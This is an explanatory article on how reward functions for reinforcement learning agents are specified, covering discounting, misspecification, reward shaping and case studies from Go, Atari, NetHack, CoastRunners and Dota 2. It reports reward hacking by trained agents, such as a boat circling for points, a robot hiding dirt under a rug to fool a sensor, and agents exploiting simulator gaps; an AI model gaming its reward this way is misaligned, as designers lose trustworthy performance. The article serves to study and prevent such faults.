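# Specifying rewards for reinforcement learning agents, from board games to open-ended tasks

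## What a reward function is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total of these numbers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, credits the method with programs that beat champions at Go and poker and with controllers for the plasma in fusion reactors. Developers also use it to improve language models at mathematics and programming, after a first round of training on internet text. In each of these projects, somebody had to choose the rule that produces the number. This rule is called the reward function, and training pushes the program towards whatever behaviour it happens to score highly.

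### States, actions and returns

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors. It also includes the calculation of the reward, because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left.

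At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, such as the position and speed of a boat, and the agent chooses an *action*, such as a turn of the rudder. One step later, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and training searches for a better policy. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task is a *trajectory*.

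The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its *return*. Chance may lead the same policy along different trajectories, so training aims at the highest return on average. Designers often *discount* later rewards as well, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting future rewards by a factor γ per step keeps their sum finite in tasks that never end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps, and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, while at γ = 1 a point on the last step is worth as much as a point on the first. Murphy leaves γ, like the reward function, to the designer, because it also affects which behaviour is best.

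All of this assumes the *reward hypothesis*, that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number. Sutton and Barto defend it by pointing to its record across many applications. Murphy thinks its truth depends on what one means by a goal. In practice, a designer has to combine speed, safety and cost into one number, and someone has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another.

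### Stating a goal in rewards

Some goals are easy to express as rewards. For chess, Sutton and Barto propose +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. For a robot escaping a maze, they suggest −1 for every step until it is out, so that the fastest escape has the highest return. They think a reward should specify what the designer wants but not how to achieve it, and they warn against rewarding progress along the way. For example, a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them while losing the game.

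The chess reward is *sparse*, meaning it arrives only once, at the end. A *dense* reward arrives at many steps, such as when a walking robot is rewarded at every step in proportion to its forward motion. Sparse rewards are often more faithful to the goal but harder to learn from. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If random play almost never reaches the goal, nearly every attempt returns zero, and the algorithm cannot tell good attempts from bad ones. Designers then resort to *reward shaping*, the addition of intermediate rewards, despite Sutton and Barto's warning. Dharna and colleagues note that shaping can make an otherwise intractable task learnable but also replaces the real objective with a proxy.

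The *true reward* is the reward that would express exactly what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats it as unavailable in practice. Designers therefore train agents with a *proxy reward*, which they either write by hand or infer from human feedback. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain that designers may choose a proxy because it is easier to measure or to optimize than the true reward. In their example, the engineers of a recommender system may care about users' well-being, but they reward clicks or minutes watched because well-being is difficult to measure.

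A proxy reward can differ from the true reward and still rank behaviours correctly. If every proxy reward is twice the true one, the same policy is best under both. *Reward misspecification* is a difference between the two that changes which behaviour counts as better.

### The practice race

The practice race is an invented, simplified version of CoastRunners, a real boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a lagoon for points. Its numbers are small enough to check by hand. The designers want a boat to finish a course as early as possible. An attempt ends when the boat finishes or after 200 steps. The course takes 100 steps and passes eight targets worth 10 points each, and crossing the finish line earns a bonus B of 50 points. A bay at the start has three more targets, also worth 10 points each, which return every 10 steps. A lap of the bay takes 10 steps and earns 30 points.

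This reward looks reasonable because the targets mark the route and the bonus is given for reaching the goal. The undiscounted returns are as follows.

| Plan | Steps used | Points from targets | Bonus | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race straight | 100 | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Ten laps, then the course | 200 | 300 + 80 | 50 | 430 |
| Twenty laps | 200 | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The plan that the designers want comes last, and the plan that never finishes comes first.

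The obvious repair is a bigger bonus, and it fails. Let k be the number of laps the boat makes before it sets out. Since the course needs 100 steps, k can be anything from 0 to 10, and the return is

30k + 80 + B.

The bonus enters this sum once, whatever k is. Doing ten laps first therefore beats racing straight to the finish by 300 points, whether B is 50 or a million. B does affect the choice between finishing late and not finishing. Ten laps and the course earn 380 + B points, while twenty laps earn 600, so finishing is better only if B exceeds 220. A designer who raised B to 300 and saw the boat begin to finish might well think the problem was solved, even though the boat would still cross the line at step 200, the last moment allowed.

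The best plan also depends on the time limit and the discount factor. With a limit of 100 steps, the boat has no time for both the laps and the course, and any bonus above 220 makes racing straight the best plan. Each lap also postpones the whole course by ten steps, which at γ = 0.99 takes nearly a tenth off the course's value. If each lap's points count at its end and the eight course targets are evenly spaced, a bonus above about 650 then makes racing straight best. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar lesson from CoastRunners. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path may encourage it to follow the path, but not if the items come back, so nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the environment it will run in.

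### What counts as reward hacking

Circling the bay twenty times is *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in its title for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Most of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably.

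More precise definitions of reward hacking disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* says hacking occurs wherever the proxy reward is much higher than the true reward for some action in some state. By that test, the eight targets on the course are as suspect as the three in the bay, yet they do no harm in themselves, because every boat that finishes passes all eight. Skalse and colleagues (2022) compare whole policies instead, and call a proxy hackable if it ranks some policy above another that is better by the true reward. This fits the race better, since the proxy ranks twenty laps above racing straight. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that hackability leaves open the most pressing question, which is whether the trained policy will do well, badly or catastrophically.

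Good behavior from a weak agent is only weak evidence that its reward function is correct. A weak training algorithm might never discover the bay. The boat would race straight and collect its 130 points, and the designers would see nothing wrong. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one misses, so correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

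### Three faults and their repairs

Unwanted behaviour can come from the reward, from the simulator or from what the agent has learned, and the repair depends on the source.

The reward function in the practice race rewards the wrong thing. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case from a block-stacking task. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Pan and colleagues divide such errors into three kinds, which they illustrate with traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes, and also wants little acceleration in order to limit emissions. A proxy reward that includes both goals but penalizes acceleration too lightly is *misweighted*. A proxy that measures average speed instead of commute time makes an *ontological*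 error, because it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. A proxy that covers only the highways has the wrong *scope*, and optimizing it may push congestion onto local streets.

Under this scheme, the practice race has an ontological error, because target points stand in for progress along the course. That is why changing the bonus could not fix it. As long as the targets carry any positive weight and later points count in full, an agent will score more by doing ten laps first than by doing none.

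A fault in the simulator can make a policy useless even when the reward is right. Suppose the designers switch to the maze rule, −1 for every step until the finish. Racing straight there now has a return of −100 and twenty laps have a return of −200, so the reward ranks them correctly. But if the simulated harbour wall has a hole in it, a boat that slips through reaches the finish in 5 steps, for a return of −5, and the resulting policy is useless on real water. Simulated robots have exploited such gaps, as when one hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. According to Dharna and colleagues, designers usually fix the bug or add the missing constraint to the environment. They admit that the boundary between a simulator fault and a faulty reward is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. In the bay, for example, the designers could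 stop rewarding repeat hits or stop the targets from returning, and either change would remove the incentive to circle.

Suppose we keep the maze rule and repair the wall, but every training course runs east. The boat may learn to head east. On a new course with the finish to the north, it then steers past every rock to the eastern shore and stays there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *goal misgeneralization* and demonstrates it in a video game, where an agent ran past a coin to the spot where coins had always been during training. The paper distinguishes this from incompetence, such as a boat running aground on unfamiliar water. To count as goal misgeneralization, the agent must get low reward in the new environment, and its trajectories must be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if its policy has no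 goal.

Langosco and colleagues also name two necessary but not sufficient conditions for the fault. Training has to be varied enough to teach real skill, and some other goal has to coincide with the intended one during training but differ from it later. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, emphasize that the fault can occur even when the agent receives correct feedback throughout training. Rewriting the reward is therefore the wrong fix for the boat, and training it on courses that run in several directions would be a better one.

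The return on the unwanted trajectory helps the designer tell the faults apart. If a correct reward gives it a low return, the agent has probably learned another goal or has not learned enough. If the return is high, the designer can ask whether the same trajectory could happen in the real task. For example, a real boat could circle a bay but not sail through a wall. The faults can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an imperfectly specified goal that then generalizes badly.

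A designer generally starts by looking for a score that the task already supplies, and adds intermediate rewards if that score arrives too rarely. If the task has no score, the designer has to write one. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, divide that job into finding measurable outcomes for the underlying objectives, selecting which outcomes to reward, and fitting the weights to people's preferences. If nobody can write suitable terms, the designer can train a model on human judgments or have a language model generate the reward. The designer should check the reward before, during and after training.

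## Taking the reward from a game's rules or score

When a task already has a score, the designer can use it as the reward. This is sound only if a higher score means better performance by the designer's standard. Board games come close to meeting this condition because their rules determine who wins. Most video games also keep score, but Dharna and colleagues caution that a game built to teach and reward human players does not necessarily give a learning program a useful signal.

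### The result of a board game

AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none, took its reward from the rules. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network to imitate human moves and then improved it in games against earlier versions of itself. The reward was 0 for every move before the end, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used no human games. Their program AlphaZero started from random play and learned chess, shogi and Go from rewards of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Setting the reward for a draw at 0 is a design decision. It makes a certain draw worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing, but a player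 who needed only a draw to win a tournament would want a higher reward for it.

A game of Go lasts around 150 moves, so a reward given only at the end is very sparse. The program can still learn from it because its opponent is a version of itself. Even when two untrained copies play at random, one of them wins, so the first games already contain some information about which moves are better. An agent alone in a maze has no opponent to beat, and may move at random for a long time without earning any reward.

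Under this reward, a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point in 2017. Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* reports that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explained that the program does not put much weight on large margins. Once a program's estimated chance of winning is close to 100 percent, a move that gives away three points has almost the same estimated value as one that keeps them, so the program has little reason to prefer the move that keeps them.

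Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace AlphaGo's weak endgame moves to a reward for winning by any margin. DeepMind had not released AlphaGo, so they measured the effect in Leela Zero, a public program built on the same method. Two strong amateurs examined 20 of its wins against a weak opponent on a small board, mixed without labels with 20 wins by the researchers' own program, SAI, which can aim for a larger margin. Leela Zero had won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 55 percent of Leela Zero's games and 90 percent of SAI's.

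The problem also appears when the program is losing. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes how AlphaGo fell behind in its fourth game against Lee Sedol and began making threats that were easy to refute and cost it points. According to Morandin and colleagues, both cases occur because the chance of winning hardly varies from move to move when it is very high or very low.

A designer entering a tournament should keep this reward because the goal is to win, but it causes problems when people use the program for something else. A student reviewing a finished game wants to know which endgame move was worth two points more, and a program that values both moves equally doesn't help. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) adds that such programs play badly in handicap games. They are also tied to the 7.5 bonus points that White received in training, although many professional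 games use 6.5.

Rewarding the margin alone would be worse. Suppose one plan wins by half a point 95 percent of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an expected margin of 0.45 points. Another plan wins by 40.5 points 20 percent of the time and otherwise loses by 5.5, for an expected margin of 3.7 points. A program that maximizes the expected margin would choose the second plan and lose 80 percent of its games.

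The SAI experiments show a milder version of this trade-off. Three strong networks, playing White against a weak one, won 97.2 percent of their games, by an average of 7.5 points, when they maximized only their chance of winning. A moderate setting raised the average winning margin to 16.6 points and lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point. When the networks were set to try to take every point, the margin rose to 31.2 points, but they won only 80.8 percent of their games.

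### KataGo's term for the margin

KataGo, an open-source Go program, combines the result with the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, wanted it to be more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. When it searches for a move, KataGo maximizes the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

Here x is the final margin in points, negative for a loss, and sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. b is the width of the board, and c sets the weight of the margin. At the start of each search, the program sets x₀ to the margin its network predicts.

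The arctan curve is steep near x₀ and flattens on both sides, so the margin term always stays between −c and c. Wu set c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. Even with c at 0.5, every win is worth more than 0.5 and every loss less than −0.5, so a loss is never worth more than a win, whatever the margin.

The term can still affect how much risk the program takes. On a 19 by 19 board with c = 0.5, finishing five points above expectation adds about 0.08. A win and a loss differ by 2 in the first term, so KataGo would give up roughly 4 percentage points of winning probability for a guaranteed gain of five points. Wu had to choose this trade-off between winning and score because the rules of Go do not specify one.

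If x₀ stayed at 0 instead of being reset, a player 57 points ahead would gain only a tenth as much from one more point as a player in an even game, and the program would play loose moves again. Wu made the curve flat at the ends so that the program would not chase unlikely but enormous gains.

Wu also got more training signal from each game, without changing the goal, by having KataGo's network predict which player will own each point on the board at the end. Wu explains that the result alone doesn't show which region lost the game, whereas the ownership map shows where the network's judgment was wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that these ownership predictions serve only to speed up training. A designer whose reward is correct but sparse can therefore add prediction targets before adding to the reward.

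### Arcade scores and clipping

Arcade games award points during play, and in experiments on Atari 2600 games the agent's reward was the increase in score at each frame. Maximum scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). In many algorithms, larger rewards cause larger adjustments to the network, so settings that suit one game may fail in another. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) solved this by *clipping* rewards during training: every positive reward became 1, every negative reward became −1, and zeros stayed the same. One algorithm could then learn all seven games in the experiment with the same settings.

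Clipping also changes the agent's goal. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every reward in a game is larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost earns several times as much as eating a pellet, but *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) observes that the agent cannot distinguish the two rewards after clipping.

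In the practice race, a finishing bonus of 300 got the boat to finish, but clipping the rewards would undo that. After clipping, each target is worth 1 and so is the bonus. If no two rewards fall on the same step, the boat earns 30 + 8 + 1 = 39 for ten laps and the course, but 60 for twenty laps. It therefore never finishes, however large the bonus was before clipping.

Atari agents nevertheless did well with clipped rewards. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests this is because collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, happens to suit many Atari games. Clipping also made learning much easier. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents to play 57 Atari games each. A standard agent's median performance across the games barely reached 60 percent of human performance with clipping and stayed close to 0 without it.

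The same paper showed that clipping was avoidable. Its method, PopArt, leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the values the network has to learn so that they are a similar size in every game. An agent using PopArt reached 110 percent of human performance with clipping and 101 percent without it. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that several large agents from 2019 and 2020, including the leading Agent57, also trained on unclipped scores. They used a different method, which compresses large values inside the learner.

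Reward clipping is still used. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), for example, trains on clipped rewards but reports the raw game score. A designer who modifies a reward to make learning easier should likewise keep measuring the original, because a rise in the modified reward doesn't show whether the modification did harm.

### CoastRunners

The practice race is modelled on an experiment in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The experiment used CoastRunners, one of the games in Universe, OpenAI's software for training agents on games and other programs. Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners as finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal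 benchmark for racing.

The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players. A benchmark that reported only scores would have ranked it above humans at racing.

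Accounts of the case differ on where the points came from. A Google DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward given to the agent, which would mean that a designer added something harmful. OpenAI, which ran the experiment, says the targets were part of the game's scoring. If so, the designers added no reward of their own, and their mistake was to trust the game's score.

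OpenAI suggested several remedies. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to complete the course. People could also judge the agent's attempts, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. But OpenAI noted that an agent trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is harmless even when the stakes are high.

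### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player must descend around 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and bring it back to the surface, a feat called *ascension*. A program can easily detect ascension, but Dharna and colleagues explain that it is too rare to provide a usable learning signal on its own. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises with killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

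*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which teams could enter trained agents, hand-written programs or a mixture of the two. The organizers ranked entries by number of ascensions, or wins, then by median score and then by mean score. They judged that a higher score in the game generally goes with better play, but they knew it was an imperfect measure. A player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, while the average in a sample of 20,000 human ascensions was 6.98 million, and some experts deliberately keep their score as low as possible while they ascend.

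No entry came close to ascending, so ranking by ascensions first had no effect and the score decided the order. The organizers reported that many teams raised their scores at the expense of progress into the dungeon. Some kept their characters on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. This probably contributed to a high rate of death by starvation, because characters who do not explore run out of food. Others stopped a game once it had reached a certain score, to save time. The best entry in the neural category seems to have stayed on the first level, and 46 percent of its games ended by quitting. The overall winner, a hand-written program, had a median score of 5,300, which the organizers considered only just above a beginner's.

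Using the median made caution more attractive. Each entry played thousands of games with different starting characters. Keeping weak characters alive a little longer raised the median, while one exceptional run by a strong character barely changed it.

Dharna and colleagues describe the agents as having learned to camp on the early levels and kill monsters. Hambro and colleagues call the restriction intentional, and the best neural entry used hand-written rules to decide when to explore and when to fight, so at least some of the camping was probably the teams' own decision. This makes NetHack weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than CoastRunners, but stronger evidence about the score, since people who understood the aim of the game still found it worthwhile to keep their agents on the early levels. The organizers proposed that later contests count achievements on the way to ascension,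 and later researchers have used language models to supply the reward for NetHack agents.

### What success at games shows

Faulty rewards became a research topic in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed reward hacking as one of five research problems. That December, Amodei and Jack Clark published the CoastRunners post, which cited the paper and presented the boat as an example of a general problem with proxy rewards.

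Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that reinforcement learning had matched or beaten people mainly where the reward was clearly defined, as in games and narrow robotic tasks. They argue that for most real tasks, nobody can write the reward as a procedure. Even for putting a peg in a hole, an agent that works from camera images usually needs a learned reward. If agents mastered games first because the rewards were clear, that success is little evidence of how well they would do on tasks that have no score.

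The evidence supports only part of this argument. In NetHack, detecting a win is trivial, but no entry came near one, so a clear goal was not enough. Agents did well on Atari games with clipped scores, which suggests that the reward did not have to be perfect. Games also have other advantages. Dharna and colleagues mention that they take little compute to simulate and often run faster than real time, and a two-player game also gives a learner an opponent of its own strength. Go has all of these advantages as well as a clear reward, so the early success there cannot show which of them mattered most.

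Much of what researchers learned from games should apply to a new task once somebody supplies a reward for it, because the learning algorithm is separate from the reward. AlphaZero, for example, learned three games with almost identical settings. The training of language models in mathematics and programming is some evidence that the lessons also apply outside games. However, a program can often check a numerical answer or run a piece of code against tests, so these successes are mostly further examples of tasks with a clear score. Results from games are good evidence of what training will do with a reward, but they give little reason to think that anyone can write the right reward for running an office.

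### Questions to ask of a found score

Before training, a designer can look for points that an agent could earn repeatedly, such as targets that return or monsters that keep arriving, and calculate how many points per step they yield. In the practice race, circling the bay earns 3 points a step and racing straight earns 1.3, so an agent with time to spare will score more by circling. Go has no repeatable points because the only reward comes at the end of the game.

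The designer should also ask whether the score can keep rising while the agent makes no progress. Checking this requires a second measurement that isn't part of the reward, such as distance along the course or the deepest dungeon level reached. In CoastRunners, a plot of score against distance would have shown the score rising while the boat stayed in the lagoon, without anyone having to watch it.

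It also helps to ask whether a good player would ignore the score. Racers in CoastRunners care about finishing, and some NetHack experts treat a low score as part of the challenge. Good Go players play to win, which is why the game's result worked so well as AlphaGo's reward. If good players ignore the score, the designer should find out what they pursue instead and try to measure that.

A score that fails one of these tests may still be useful as part of a reward. In NetHack, for example, better play generally goes with a higher score. When a score is sound but too sparse, designers add intermediate rewards, as they did for Dota 2, StarCraft II and Minecraft.

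## Adding intermediate rewards for long games

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions in 2019, made about 20,000 decisions per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares this with around 80 moves in chess. If the only reward is the result, the training algorithm has to judge all 20,000 decisions by a single number. A lost game may contain thousands of good decisions, and the result doesn't show which they were. This is the *credit assignment problem*. Averaging over many games can solve it, because good decisions turn up slightly more often in winning games. But each decision affects the result less in a longer game, so the algorithm needs more games to learn from.

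Discounting adds a second difficulty. In OpenAI's smaller experiments, the discount factor gave the program a horizon of 180 seconds, so a reward three minutes away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and a win 45 minutes away counts for less than a millionth. With a horizon of one hour, that win would count for 47 percent, but the algorithm would have to account for an hour of consequences for every decision.

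Designers therefore turn to reward shaping. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, compares this to teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The dog first earns a treat for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. The trainer watches the dog and changes the rule as it improves. Adjusting the rule this way is less practical with a program, which may make millions of attempts under the same rule and so has many chances to find other ways of earning the reward.

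### Potential-based shaping

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, because it earned reward on part of each circle and lost none on the rest. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) uses this case to motivate a theorem that designers can use to avoid the problem.

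The theorem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s) (phi), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a more promising state usually earns something, and moving back costs about as much. Over three steps, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

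[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did on the way. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, and a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one. In a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀) there too.

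Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to the rewards except rescaling may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The γ in the formula matters, although Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave it out. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent follows a ten-step loop, starting at a potential of 0, gaining 5 points on the first step and losing them on the last. With a plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the loop is worth 5 − 5 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.43, because the loss comes later and is discounted more. With γ included, the agent earns 4.95 on the first step and loses 0.05 for every step it stays at the higher potential, so the loop is worth exactly 0.

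### Shaping the practice race

Suppose the designers of the practice race drop the points for targets and use the maze rule, −1 for every step until the finish. A boat that steers at random will rarely reach the finish, so they add a reward for progress. Let Φ be the percentage of the course completed, assume no discounting, and suppose each lap of the bay moves the boat 5 percentage points forward and then 5 back. Potential-based shaping gives +5 and then −5, for a total of 0 per lap. A rule that rewards only forward movement gives 5 per lap, so twenty laps earn a progress reward of 100, as much as completing the whole course.

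| Plan | −1 per step | Forward-only bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race straight | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Ten laps, then the course | −200 | 150 | 0 |
| Twenty laps | −200 | 100 | 0 |

At this size, the forward-only bonus still leaves racing straight as the best plan. Each lap earns 5 but loses 10 for its ten steps, so the totals are 0, −50 and −100. But designers who found learning too slow might triple the bonus. Each lap would then earn 15, the totals would be 200, 250 and 100, and the best plan would be to do ten laps first. The potential-based bonus doesn't change the order of the plans at any size.

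The zeros in the last column depend on what happens when the attempt ends. One step before the finish, the boat has collected 99 points, and setting Φ to 0 at the finish removes them. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this is necessary because shaping normally subtracts each potential on the following step, and no step follows the last one. Without the correction, a boat that finished would earn 100 points more than one that ran out of time. That would suit the designers of this race, but in other tasks it could change the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that this is because an agent can influence the state in which it ends.

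The theorem also means that potential-based shaping preserves mistakes in the original reward. If the designers add it to the race's original score, with its returning targets, the three plans still return 130, 430 and 600, and circling the bay is still the best plan. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated cleaning robot. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a cheap sensor read the floor as clean either way. Osei rewarded the sensor's reading and used potential-based shaping to guide the robot to the dirt and the bin. After 500 attempts at the task, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor, using the rug twice and never delivering any dirt. After Osei added a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it, and mixed in demonstrations of proper cleaning,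 the robot stopped using the rug and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem doesn't establish how soon training will find the best policy, even with a correct reward. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state, and correct it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that for such algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess at how valuable each state is. A perfect guess would make learning easy, but a designer who had one would already have solved most of the task. A bad guess misdirects the agent until experience corrects the estimates.

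Klassen describes a rough potential that Ng and colleagues used for a five-stage task, in which the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of stages completed and t is the estimated number of steps from the start to the goal. If t is 100 and the agent has two flags, the potential is −50, since about half the task remains. The same method works for any long game that a designer can divide into stages.

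In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much the guess matters. Their agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid through the only gap in a line of lava, and could see only a 7 by 7 area around itself. They trained it ten times with each of several added rewards.

| Added reward | Success after training | Attempts ending in lava, first 500,000 steps | Runs that never learned |
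|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% | 3 of 10 |
| Potential from shortest safe path | 93% | 28.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Forward-only bonus, straight-line distance | 0% | 7.7% | 10 of 10 |

The shortest-path potential led the agent to the gap. The straight-line potential did not account for the lava and gave no clear benefit over no shaping. The forward-only bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential, but the agent kept the reward when it moved away again, and it went round in loops collecting more. The forward-only bonus also failed in all ten runs on an easier grid with a wall in place of the lava.

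Setting the potential to 0 at the end of an attempt caused the extra deaths. The potential rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, but falling into the lava also ends the attempt and so sets the potential to 0. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal therefore earned about 0.5 immediately for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole attempt, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the ordinary reward distinguishes the two outcomes. The best policy still avoids lava, but an agent that has only begun to learn may step into it for the immediate 0.5.

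Even good potentials can fail. On the grid with the wall, when the agent could see only a 5 by 5 area, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, although every run without shaping succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small reward the formula gives for standing still far from the goal. They shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. The experiments cover only two small tasks and one learning algorithm, so the success rates may not hold in large games. They do show that a designer should compare a shaped agent with an unshaped one before relying on the theorem.

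The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) observes that both the learner and the information guiding it change during training in current systems, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to these systems.

### Dota 2

Berner and colleagues based OpenAI Five's reward loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees do not apply. Team members who knew the game chose the reward terms at the start of the project and made only minor changes afterwards. These are some of the weights.

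| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero |
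| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero |

The penalty for killing an enemy offsets part of the reward for the gold and experience that a kill also brings. Together, these earned more than the designers thought a kill was worth.

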